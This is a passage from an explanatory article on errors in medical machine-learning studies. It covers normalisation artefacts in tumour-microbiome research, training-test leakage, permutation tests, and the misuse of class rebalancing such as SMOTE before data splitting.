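The second part, supervised normalisation of microarrays (SNM), estimates how much of each feature's variation comes from factors the analyst wants to keep, such as the disease, and how much from those to be removed, such as the sequencing centre. It then subtracts the unwanted variation.

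Suppose that one centre sequenced all samples of cancer A, with one million reads each, and another sequenced all samples of cancer B, with four million each. A virus absent from every sample now has the value −1 in cancer A and −3 in cancer B. The difference of 2 comes from the number of reads, but the procedure cannot separate the effect of the centre from that of the disease, because each centre sequenced only one cancer. Attributing the difference to the centre will also erase any real difference between the cancers, while attributing it to the disease will make the absent virus a perfect marker. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires information from outside the dataset.

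If class and centre overlap only partly, the procedure can still estimate both effects, but the estimates are unstable because they depend on the patients whose class is unusual for their centre, such as the few healthy patients from hospital A in the first section. With two classes and two centres, the variance of the estimated class difference grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between class and centre. For the two hospitals, *r* is 0.8 and the factor is 2.8. At 0.95 the factor is about 10, and at 1 the formula divides by zero. The procedure subtracts the estimated centre effect from the data and leaves in the estimated class difference, including its errors. Each error may be small, but a classifier can add up hundreds of them, one for each microbe.

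The blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) describes a simulation of 200 samples in four batches, labelled with two invented diseases that had no effect on the data. When the labels were random, SNM removed the batch effect and added no obvious groups. In a second run, two batches contained only disease A, while about five in six samples in the other two had disease B. This time, SNM made the samples cluster by disease.

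Poore and colleagues had given the procedure the type of sample, such as tumour, normal tissue or blood. They had not given it the type of cancer, according to a later correction to the post. However, sample type is the class that the models separating tumours from normal tissue had to predict. Gihawi and colleagues found an example in head and neck cancer, where all 906 samples had zero reads of *Mulikevirus*. After normalisation, the 70 normal samples still had lower values than the tumours, and this virus became the model's most important feature.

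For the models that distinguished one cancer from another, the information presumably entered through the sequencing centre and the hospital, which the procedure also corrected for. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, note that ten types of cancer, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina's sequencing centre. If a correction shifts all zeros from one source by the same amount, they share a new value that identifies the source, and often the cancer too. This probably explains the *Hepandensovirus* values, but it is not proven, since Gihawi and colleagues could not establish exactly where the normalisation went wrong.

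### The defence and the retraction

Sepich-Poore and colleagues denied that normalisation had created the signal. They divided the samples by sequencing centre and, within each centre, trained separate models on the raw and the normalised counts. The two kinds of model had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar microbes. They conceded that cancers were unevenly spread across centres and hospitals, so normalisation could in theory have introduced information about cancer type, but considered the practical effect minimal. They also repeated the analysis with newer methods for removing human reads and could still tell the cancers apart, with average AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97 for tumours.

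Their comparison shows that the raw counts contain something that predicts cancer type within a centre, but not that it is microbes living in tumours. The critics replied in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) that the hospital supplying a sample predicted its cancer type with a median AUC of 0.92, even within a single sequencing centre. A model could therefore do well by recognising each hospital's contaminants, much as networks recognise hospitals in X-rays. A signal in the raw counts also does not explain the accurate models built entirely from zeros.

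Gihawi and colleagues also mention a theoretical argument that nearly empty features can become associated with a disease without any leak. The logarithmic step could produce such an association, because the value it gives to a zero depends on the sample's total reads, which might differ between diseases for biological reasons. Even then, the feature named after a shrimp virus would be measuring total reads rather than the virus.

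*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024, with all its authors' agreement. The notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, says that expert review confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". Rob Knight, who led the study, said the retraction was warranted but maintained that the major conclusions are true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

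More than a dozen other studies had already used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew their study, which had predicted survival and drug response from tumour microbes, because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method (*Retraction Note*). The journal iMeta issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study that linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma.

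### What remains after the corrections

Better methods still detect microbes where doctors would expect them. Ge and colleagues analysed 5,734 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They found more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumour samples. Only one of the 66 non-tumour samples in the dataset had more than 1,000 reads from the most common cancer-causing strain. The researchers found no evidence of a microbial community in any type of cancer.

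Gihawi and colleagues analysed 8,908 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme with much weaker batch effects, so they did not need batch correction. Only colorectal cancer had a microbial signature that reliably distinguished it from the other cancers, with a positive predictive value of 95%, and they saw the same pattern in two other collections. Sequencing also agreed with the standard clinical test for papillomavirus in 47 of 48 oral cancers.

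Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, studied 16,369 tumour genomes from the same British project. In most types of cancer, they could not distinguish the microbes from background contamination, but they found communities of bacteria, fungi and other organisms in tumours of the mouth and digestive tract. The two British studies share patients, so they do not confirm each other independently, but their results, obtained with different methods, both contradict the claim that almost every cancer has a distinct microbial signature.

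### An earlier dispute over ovarian cancer

A similar dispute began two decades earlier over a blood test for ovarian cancer. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002), in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, analysed blood proteins with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by the ratio of their mass to their charge. Their pattern identified all 50 cancers in the test set and misclassified 3 of 66 women without cancer. Sorace and Zhan (2003), in *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*, examined a later dataset from the same group and separated patients from controls using a ratio of 2.79, which is far too low for a protein. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, compared three of the group's experiments and found that patterns from one failed in the others. The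 laboratory had apparently changed its procedure halfway through one experiment. Differences in the type of chip used might explain why the patterns changed between experiments, but not why noise separated patients from controls within a single experiment. The laboratory had probably processed the two groups differently.

### How to test a processing step

The quickest check is to tabulate the values of the model's ten most influential features in each class, before and after processing. If a feature separates the classes only after processing, the researchers need to explain why. *Race-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (Coster, Margalit and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to a study of fungi in tumours that had used the same normalisation. The third most important feature for recognising prostate tumours was a fungus with no reads in 665 of 666 samples. Yet a simple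 cut-off on its normalised values flagged 351 samples as tumours, 332 of them correctly.

Coster and colleagues then processed the data with 14 combinations of methods and accepted a difference only if it appeared in all of them. This guards against an artefact of one method. Neither this check nor the comparison of raw and processed values can remove a batch effect that is already in the raw counts and survives every correction.

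Someone who knows the field should also judge whether the top features are plausible. Zhu and colleagues note that the most important microbe in the original bladder cancer model normally lives on seaweed, and the one in the prostate cancer model normally lives in hot vents on the sea floor. An odd feature is a reason to investigate but does not prove an error, as Gihawi and colleagues also say. A plausible feature is even weaker evidence that the model is right. Dohlman and colleagues sequenced control samples to which they had added no DNA and found common human skin bacteria, which a reader might easily accept as residents of a tumour.

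A stricter test is to train the usual model only on features that cannot carry a signal, such as microbes with no raw reads or the part of a mass spectrum that contains only noise. The analyst first processes these features together with the rest of the data. The AUC should then be about 0.5, and anything clearly higher must come from the processing or from the way the laboratory handled the samples. The analyst does not need to know what went wrong to run this test, so Gihawi and colleagues could demonstrate the error without locating it in the code.

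The last check is to shuffle the labels and run everything again:

1. Before any processing, shuffle the labels among the samples from each centre, so that every centre keeps its original number of patients in each class.
2. Repeat the whole analysis with these labels, from normalisation to the final score.
3. Do this many times and compare the scores with the real one.

Shuffling the labels can reveal artificial marks left by normalisation only if it is done before normalisation. Sepich-Poore and colleagues reported that their scores fell when they scrambled labels or counts. But if an analyst shuffles the labels after normalisation, the score will fall whether or not the data contain artificial marks, because any marks still match the true labels, not the shuffled ones.

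It also matters that labels are shuffled within each centre, because shuffling them across the whole dataset breaks their link to the centre, and in the simulation SNM did no visible harm when that link was absent. If the link is preserved and the model still beats guessing, part of its score comes from the centre, through either the raw data or the correction. Some of the improvement over guessing may also arise because the analyst fitted the normalisation to training and test patients together, a form of leakage that the next section covers.

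If each centre supplied only one class, shuffling within centres changes nothing, so the check is impossible. Sepich-Poore and colleagues themselves write that only proper experimental design avoids the bias of batch correction. That means collecting every class at every centre and processing the samples in random order.

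## Separating training data from test data

Leakage occurs when a model has access to information that it would not have in real use, and it usually makes the test score too high. It can occur even when the data are genuine, the groups are comparable and the laboratory work is careful, so it needs a separate check.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews of such errors from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024, many of them medical. The true number is probably higher, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

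### Three kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings. One heading is a lack of clean separation between training and test data, which can occur when developers use the test patients to choose the model's inputs. A prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people contained this error. A re-analysis without the error found no predictive power, according to *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024). The 2017 paper, since retracted, had been cited 254 times.

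Another kind of leakage comes from giving the model features it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the drugs used to treat it. Doctors do not have this information about an undiagnosed patient, and a patient who already takes the drugs does not need the prediction.

The last category is test data that do not represent the people a study makes claims about. One study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosis in real practice.

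Kapoor and Narayanan also count the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues as a case of leakage, which makes the term broad enough to cover most shortcuts. Treating leakage and shortcuts as separate problems is more practical, because a better split can stop the same patient from appearing in both training and test data but cannot remove a hospital's marker from the X-rays.

### Using the future to predict the past

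Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each stay, mostly for billing. Coders typically do this after the patient has gone home and do not record when the doctor made the diagnosis, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains. A model that uses these codes to predict what will happen during the same stay is therefore using information that would not be available at the time of the prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a model that predicts death in hospital using a code for brain death. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of hospital records, come with explicit warnings against this practice.

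A feature can also be part of the label's definition. *Label leakage unmasked* examined autism screening models trained on questionnaire answers. The labels came from a rule applied to the same answers, so the models only had to reconstruct the rule. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found a similar problem in studies that detected kidney disease from the laboratory values that define it.

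No way of splitting the patients exposes these errors, because a feature that a doctor would not yet have is just as informative in the test data as in the training data. The only way to find them is to check whether each feature's value would be available at the moment of prediction.

A random split lets a model train on later patients and then predict the outcomes of earlier ones. This can't happen in practice, because a hospital that starts using a model in January has no records from the following summer. If the claim is about future patients, all training data should come from before the test period.

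### The same patient on both sides

Many medical datasets contain several records per person, such as repeated recordings or the slices of one scan. If developers split the data by record, the same person can appear in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by recognising people rather than disease.

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, measured the effect on 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery. Each person performed 5 to 10 sideways hops, 623 in total, and the researchers used ten types of model to predict from the movements whether the person was afraid of another injury. Each person's answer to one questionnaire item set the label for all of their hops. Guessing would be right about half the time.

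| Model | Accuracy, hops split at random | Accuracy, whole person left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 91% | 69% |
| Extra trees | 91% | 66% |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 64% |

The nearest-neighbours model looks up the most similar hops in the training data, and those are often other hops by the same person. Logistic regression is less flexible and gained less from the leak. The random split therefore also exaggerated the nearest-neighbours model's lead over logistic regression, which was 21 points under that split but only 5 points on new people.

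Even the figures in the last column may be too high. Karbalaie and colleagues used ten features that they had apparently ranked using the labels of all participants, including those in the test data, which is another form of leakage. They fixed the features before the experiment and argue that no test information influenced the choice. The comparison between the two ways of splitting still holds, since both used the same ten features.

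Brain scans have the same problem on a larger scale, because one scan consists of many slices. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy was 94% when they split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by person.

Which records must stay together depends on the claim:

| The model is meant for | Keep on one side of the split |
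|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospitals | All records of a person, and preferably of close relatives |
| Patients at a new hospital | All patients of a hospital |
| Future patients | Everyone before a chosen date in training, everyone after it in the test |

In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) trained a model to predict three-year survival from gene data, using 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The model had an AUC of 0.717 when samples from the same study could be in both the training and test data, and 0.682 when each study was held out in turn for testing. The difference is modest, but it would be larger if the studies differed more in how many patients survived.

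### Duplicates and the metabolic-pathway benchmark

Duplicates in a shared dataset can undermine a series of papers. Cells build and break down molecules in networks of reactions called metabolic pathways. Several teams have trained models to predict from a molecule's structure which of 11 pathway categories it belongs to. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted memberships that are correct with the share of true memberships that the model found. These scores rose from 0.73 in 2011 to 0.92 and 0.93 in 2020 and 0.95 in 2022.

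Huckvale and Moseley (2024), in *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning*, found that only 4,929 of the 6,648 entries in the dataset used since 2020 were distinct, and the rest were exact copies. When they re-ran the 2022 model without the copies, its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The 2011 score of 0.73 came from a different, smaller dataset, so it is unclear how much real progress has been made since then.

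The copies made up 26% of the entries, but 2,535 entries (38%) had at least one identical twin. In tenfold cross-validation with random folds, a test entry's twin is in the training data about nine times out of ten, so the model had already been trained on at least a third of the test entries and their answers.

The drop of 12 points reflects more than leakage. The copied molecules belonged to 2.8 categories on average and the others to 1.1, so removing the copies left a smaller share of positive examples in every category, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. However, 0.82 may itself be too high, because the 2022 code tested the model after each of 200 rounds of training and reported the best result. Huckvale and Moseley kept this procedure to make the comparison fair.

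The team that introduced the dataset disagreed about the effect of the duplicates. The journal retracted and replaced the team's paper in July 2024, and the notice, *Retraction and replacement of: A deep learning architecture for metabolic pathway prediction* (2024), states that the results "remain unchanged" without the duplicates but gives no figures. This does not strictly contradict Huckvale and Moseley's finding, because they had re-run a different team's model.

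Moseley (2024, *In the AI science boom, beware*) also points out that journals often expect a new method to beat earlier ones, so an inflated score can keep honest work from being published. He credits two of the teams with sharing their data and code, without which the error would have been almost impossible to find.

### Choosing features before splitting

Gene studies often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, so developers tend to train the model only on the genes that differ most between the classes. If they select those genes using the full dataset and cross-validate afterwards, the model can get a perfect score even when the data are random numbers.

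*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation in which each dataset had 20 samples with 6,000 random gene values each. The researchers arbitrarily assigned ten samples to each class. Because the classes did not differ, an unbiased test should produce about 10 errors in 20 predictions.

| Procedure | Errors in 20 predictions |
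|---|---|
| Choose genes, train and test on the same 20 samples | None in 98.2% of datasets |
| Choose genes on all 20 samples, then leave out one at a time | None in 90.2% of datasets |
| Leave out one sample, then choose genes on the other 19 | Median of 11 |

A rough calculation shows why the middle procedure fails. The average value of a random gene always differs slightly between two groups of ten samples. Among 6,000 independent genes, the ten with the largest differences will typically each separate the groups by at least 1.6 standard deviations. If a model adds up these ten genes, the differences add up to 16, while the random variation grows only to √10, or about 3.2. The groups are then about five standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies fewer than 1 in 100 samples.

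Leaving out a sample after the genes are chosen is too late, because its values have already influenced the choice, so the chosen genes tend to fit its label. If developers leave the sample out first and then choose genes again, its values for those genes have nothing to do with its label, and the model can only guess.

The correct procedure still gave from 0 to 20 errors in individual datasets, so a good result on 20 patients is weak evidence that a model works, even without leakage.

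Simon also cites a study that predicted the return of breast cancer. Among 44 women who stayed free of the disease, the error rate was 27% with the improper method and 41% with full cross-validation. The study reported the 41% rate only in an online supplement.

Choosing features on the full dataset is still a common mistake. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* reports that ADHD detection studies frequently make it. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found it in 34 of 95 articles, and faulty splits in 41. The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leaks and 86% for those without. The two sets of analyses come from different studies, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

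### How much each leak matters

Rosenblatt and colleagues deliberately introduced leaks and measured how they affected models trained on brain scans. The models used the strength of the connections between brain regions to predict age and scores for reasoning and attention problems. The table shows the results for one dataset of children and young people. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The other rows show how much each leak changed that correlation.

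| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing features on all data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20% of the people | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives on both sides of the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correcting for scan site on all data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Adjusting for background variables on all data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

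Leakage inflated performance most where the signal was weakest. The scans contained almost no usable information about attention problems, yet leaky feature selection made the models appear to predict them reasonably well. Age was so easy to predict that leakage barely raised the score. Leaky feature selection also changed which brain connections the models relied on, so a nearly correct score does not guarantee a correct interpretation.

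Leaks that were harmless in this dataset may affect results in others. Most participants had no relatives in the dataset. When the researchers repeated the test on twins from another dataset, splitting relatives between the training and test data raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04. They also expect site correction to have a large effect if all patients come from one site and all healthy people from another.

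The effect of leakage also depends on sample size. The largest dataset, with almost 8,000 children, was the least affected by leaky feature selection, probably because leaving some people out of a sample that large barely changes which features are selected. In samples of 100, the effect of the family leak on predictions of reasoning scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.25, depending on the sample and the split.

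Developers also often scale values or fill in missing ones using all the data, including the test data. Scaling with the overall mean gives the model some information about the test patients but none about their labels, so the effect is often small. Filling in missing values can do more damage, particularly if the method uses the label to estimate them. Outside medicine, Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers claiming that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, and found that three had mishandled filled-in data. After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the other.

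Leakage in individual studies can also affect summaries of the evidence. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) examined a meta-analysis that had concluded that brain scans predict the success of depression treatment better than clinical data do. According to Korkmaz, it found enough leakage among the included studies to affect such conclusions.

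### The correct order of operations

1. Write down for which patients, and at what moment, the model will make predictions. Delete every feature that a doctor would not have by then.
2. Remove duplicates, and link every record to its patient, family and hospital.
3. Split the data by whatever will be new in use, such as the patient or the hospital, and put the test part away.
4. On the training part alone, work out how to fill gaps and scale values, choose features, balance the classes if necessary, tune the settings and fit the model.
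5. Apply all of this unchanged to the test part. For example, scale a test patient's blood glucose with the mean of the training patients.
6. Score the test part once.

In cross-validation, developers must repeat steps 4 and 5 from scratch for every fold. To tune the model, they must also split each fold's training data again, which is called nested cross-validation. The selected genes will usually differ between folds, which is not a problem. As Simon explains, the score measures the model-building procedure rather than any one model. The developers can then run that procedure on all samples to obtain the model they will use.

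### The label-permutation test

Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels, as described in the previous section, can also reveal leakage. If the average AUC over several hundred shuffles is clearly above 0.5, the analysis leaks. The *p*-value for the real score is (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles). With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.002.

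As with normalisation, order matters: the analyst must shuffle the labels first and rerun the whole pipeline each time. With Simon's random genes, choosing genes before setting aside test data usually gives a perfect score. If the analyst keeps those genes and then shuffles the labels, the model will make about 10 errors in 20, and the original perfect score will look like strong evidence of a real signal. Shuffling the labels before choosing the genes again will give a perfect score nearly every time, which exposes the leak. Ambroise and McLachlan did this with real gene data in 2002 and got an error rate of zero on shuffled labels, according to the textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*.

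Patient data with shuffled labels are more realistic than random numbers because they keep the natural correlations between genes, which is why *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* used them. Shuffling labels can also test a single step of the analysis. *Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures* shuffled the labels 10,000 times, repeated the preprocessing and gene selection each time, and counted how many genes still appeared to be linked to the disease.

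Even rerunning the whole pipeline with shuffled labels misses some leaks. For example, if a code for brain death gives away the label, shuffling breaks the link between them, so the shuffled scores fall to chance and the real score looks excellent. The test also misses any other feature recorded after the time of prediction, as well as questionnaire answers that define the label. It also cannot show whether the test patients resemble those seen in practice.

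Shuffling the labels can reveal repeated patients only if all of a person's records keep a common label. In the hopping study, a model that recognises people will then still beat chance, which exposes the leak. If the analyst gave each hop its own random label, recognising the person would not help the model, and the leak would stay hidden. Duplicates also need to share a label.

### Audit software

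Korkmaz wrote bioLeak, a package for the statistical language R, to automate some of these checks. It splits data by patient, laboratory batch, study or time, and fits scaling and similar steps on the training data only. It also runs permutation tests and searches for near-duplicates and for features that predict the label suspiciously well.

By default, the package retrains the model after each shuffle. A faster option keeps the original predictions and compares them with shuffled labels. Korkmaz tested the faster option on 9,000 simulated datasets and found that it could not distinguish leakage from a real signal. It gave a significant result in 84% of the datasets that had a real signal but no leakage. Among datasets with 100 patients and a real signal, the rate was 57% without leakage and 65% with a feature that contained future information.

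The search for suspicious features can also miss leaks. In the ovarian cancer data, Korkmaz planted a copy of the outcome blurred with random noise. It scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the alarm threshold of 0.9, although a second test that considers all features together did respond. The package also found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples split between training and test data, even when whole studies were left out. Korkmaz argues that these pairs did not inflate the score from this split because it keeps samples from the same study together. But every counted pair crosses the split and so must come from two different studies, which means that keeping each study together does not rule out an effect. The number of true duplicates is unknown because the count depends on the chosen similarity threshold.

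Software can rerun only the steps it controls. If someone chose the genes in a spreadsheet before loading the data, every later check starts from the contaminated selection. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers also justify the split, the features and the choice of test data by answering 21 written questions. Readers can verify the answers only if the researchers share their code and data.

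## Handling unbalanced classes

In most medical datasets, healthy people far outnumber sick people. A model can then score well while missing the patients it should find, even if the data are genuine and nothing has leaked from the test set. The model in the first section that calls everybody healthy is the extreme example. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020), a critique of models that predict preterm birth, gives a real one. One study had reported 89% accuracy, but always predicting a full-term birth would have been right in 86% of its cases.

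Readers need to know the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, to interpret an accuracy figure or work out how many positive results are true.

### Which measure shows what

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are true, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. The general formula is:

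positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table compares this test with a model that classifies everyone as healthy, at three levels of prevalence. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

| Model | Prevalence | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
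| Always "healthy" | 5% | 95% | 50% | 0.50 | nobody flagged |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity | 5% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 32% |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity | 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 8% |

Accuracy ranks the useless model highest. Balanced accuracy and AUC show that it is useless, but for another model they stay at 90% and 0.90 as the disease becomes rarer, even though the share of false alarms among its positive results rises from 10% to 92%. Balanced accuracy also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, although missing a disease and raising a false alarm seldom do equal medical harm.

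A study that tests on equal numbers of sick and healthy people can report a positive predictive value of 90% for a test that would reach 8% in screening. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of studies that had rebalanced their data and read 110 of them in full. In 46 of those, the researchers had rebalanced the test data too, so the scores did not describe any real population.

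A precision-recall curve shows false alarms better than a ROC curve does. It plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) at every cut-off. Random guessing gives an area under this curve (PR-AUC) equal to the prevalence, rather than the 0.5 it gives under a ROC curve. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports a model for undiagnosed diabetes with an AUC of 0.84 but a PR-AUC of only 0.14, at a prevalence of 4%. The model did better than guessing, but most of the people it flagged would not have diabetes.

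PR-AUC can also make a model look better than it is. Another model in the same study, for patients with sepsis, had a PR-AUC of 0.97 but an AUC of 0.70. The "positive" outcome was survival, and since 92.6% of the patients survived, guessing would have given a PR-AUC of about 0.93. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to interpret without checking which class the paper counts as positive.

None of these measures tests calibration. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gives every patient a risk equal to the prevalence is right on average but can't separate patients with the disease from those without it. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), reflects both calibration and the ability to separate patients. But when a disease is rare, even a useless model can score close to 0, the perfect score. At a prevalence of 2%, a model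 that gives everyone a risk of zero scores 0.02.

### Four ways to rebalance training data

Many developers respond to imbalance by changing the training data. If 50 of 1,000 training patients are sick, random undersampling keeps those 50 and 50 randomly chosen healthy patients, and discards the other 900. Random oversampling instead duplicates the records of randomly chosen sick patients until there are 950 sick records, to match the 950 healthy ones.

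SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents 900 new sick patients instead. It takes a real one, finds the five most similar sick patients, picks one of them at random and places a new patient somewhere on the line between the two:

new patient = patient + λ × (neighbour − patient), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

If the patient is 60 years old with a blood glucose of 8.0, the neighbour is 70 with 10.0, and λ is 0.3, the new patient is 63 with a glucose of 8.6. The method was designed for continuous measurements, and Andersen and colleagues warn that it can produce combinations of values that no real patient would have. It is still very popular, and Intharah and colleagues report that more than 34,000 works cite the 2002 paper that introduced it.

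Class weighting multiplies the penalty for errors on sick patients, here by 19, so that both classes contribute equally to the loss. The data stay unchanged, but for the log-loss, this is equivalent to including each sick patient 19 times.

None of these methods adds information about the disease. They also do not help if the model ignores the smaller class because of a bad setting, as in Han's kidney and breast cancer results (next section). Nor do they help if some groups of patients are scarce in both classes, which is a problem for the subgroup tests.

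### Preterm births: oversampling before the split

Rebalancing can also cause leakage. Electrohysterography records the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the abdomen. A public database released in 2008 holds 300 such recordings, 262 from pregnancies that went to term and 38 from pregnancies that ended before 37 weeks. Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies of this database, many with near-perfect scores. They suspected that the researchers in 11 of these studies had oversampled before separating training from test data.

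To match the 262 term recordings, SMOTE has to create 224 artificial preterm ones. It makes each from two real preterm recordings, so each of the 38 real ones is used in about 12 artificial ones. If the researchers then split the data into ten folds, the training data contain about 11 artificial recordings made from each real preterm recording in the test fold. About 85% of the preterm recordings in the test fold are themselves artificial, and most of the real recordings used to make them are in the training data. The model can therefore score well by recognising near-copies of its training data.

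Vandewiele and colleagues used random numbers to show how strong the effect is. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features each and labelled a random 10% as positive, so there was nothing to learn. When they applied SMOTE before the split, the AUC was 0.95. It was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE.

They then rebuilt the 11 studies with similar features, the same type of model and the same oversampling method. The table lists the studies by first author. The last two columns give the AUC, even where the original study reported accuracy.

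| Study | Published score | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | AUC, oversampling after the split | AUC, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fergus 2013 | AUC 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Ren 2015 | AUC 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Idowu 2015 | AUC 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Ahmed 2016 | AUC 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fergus 2016 | AUC 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Jager 2018 | AUC 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
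| Peng 2020 (early recordings) | AUC 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Hussain 2015 | accuracy 83% | 86% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Acharya 2017 | accuracy 97% | 98% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Hoseinzadeh 2018 | accuracy 96% | 94% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Khan 2019 | accuracy 96% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.55 |

When the team oversampled first, which is the wrong order, every rebuilt score came within five points of the published one. The correct order lowered the AUC to between 0.47 and 0.62, and the best result after trying 19 oversampling methods and tuning their settings was 0.65. The evidence is indirect because it rests on reconstructions, and some original papers lacked details. But the team filled the gaps as favourably as it could and still came close to the published scores only by oversampling first.

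Correct oversampling raised the AUC in all 11 rows, by 0.02 to 0.11, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems because the 11 studies all use the same patients and there were only 38 preterm recordings. When the team resampled the data, the AUC of a single feature typically varied by 0.04 or more.

The error is still common. Intharah and colleagues read 110 studies and found that 46 had rebalanced the whole dataset before splitting it, the same number as had tested on rebalanced data. After weighting by period, they estimate that 37% of all applications rebalance before splitting, with no clear trend over time.

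Oversampling before cross-validation can often be spotted from a large jump in AUC, because rebalancing normally changes the AUC very little. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* (2026) concerns children whose ureter becomes blocked by fragments after treatment for kidney stones. The cross-validated AUC rose from 0.892 on the original data to 0.994 after SMOTE, as one would expect if the oversampling came before the cross-validation. The researchers called such estimates inflated and chose a method that removes some patients instead of adding synthetic ones, which gave an AUC of 0.932.

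### What balancing does to a predicted risk

Even in the right order, rebalancing changes what the model's output means. As in the two-hospital example, the odds of disease for a patient are the odds before looking at the patient's data multiplied by the likelihood ratio of those data. The odds before looking are the prevalence odds, meaning prevalence / (1 − prevalence). So for the same patient:

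- true odds = likelihood ratio × true prevalence odds
- model odds = likelihood ratio × training prevalence odds

Dividing the first line by the second removes the likelihood ratio and leaves the correction:

true odds = model odds × true prevalence odds / training prevalence odds

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients predicts a risk of 80% in a population where the true prevalence is 5%. The model odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, the training prevalence odds are 1, and the true prevalence odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19. The true odds are therefore 4 × (1/19) / 1 = 4/19, which is a risk of 4/23, or about 17%.

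The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. A cut-off of 50% on the balanced model therefore picks out the same patients as a cut-off of 5% on a model trained on the original data, provided both have learned the same likelihood ratios. Lowering the cut-off flags more sick patients without changing the data.

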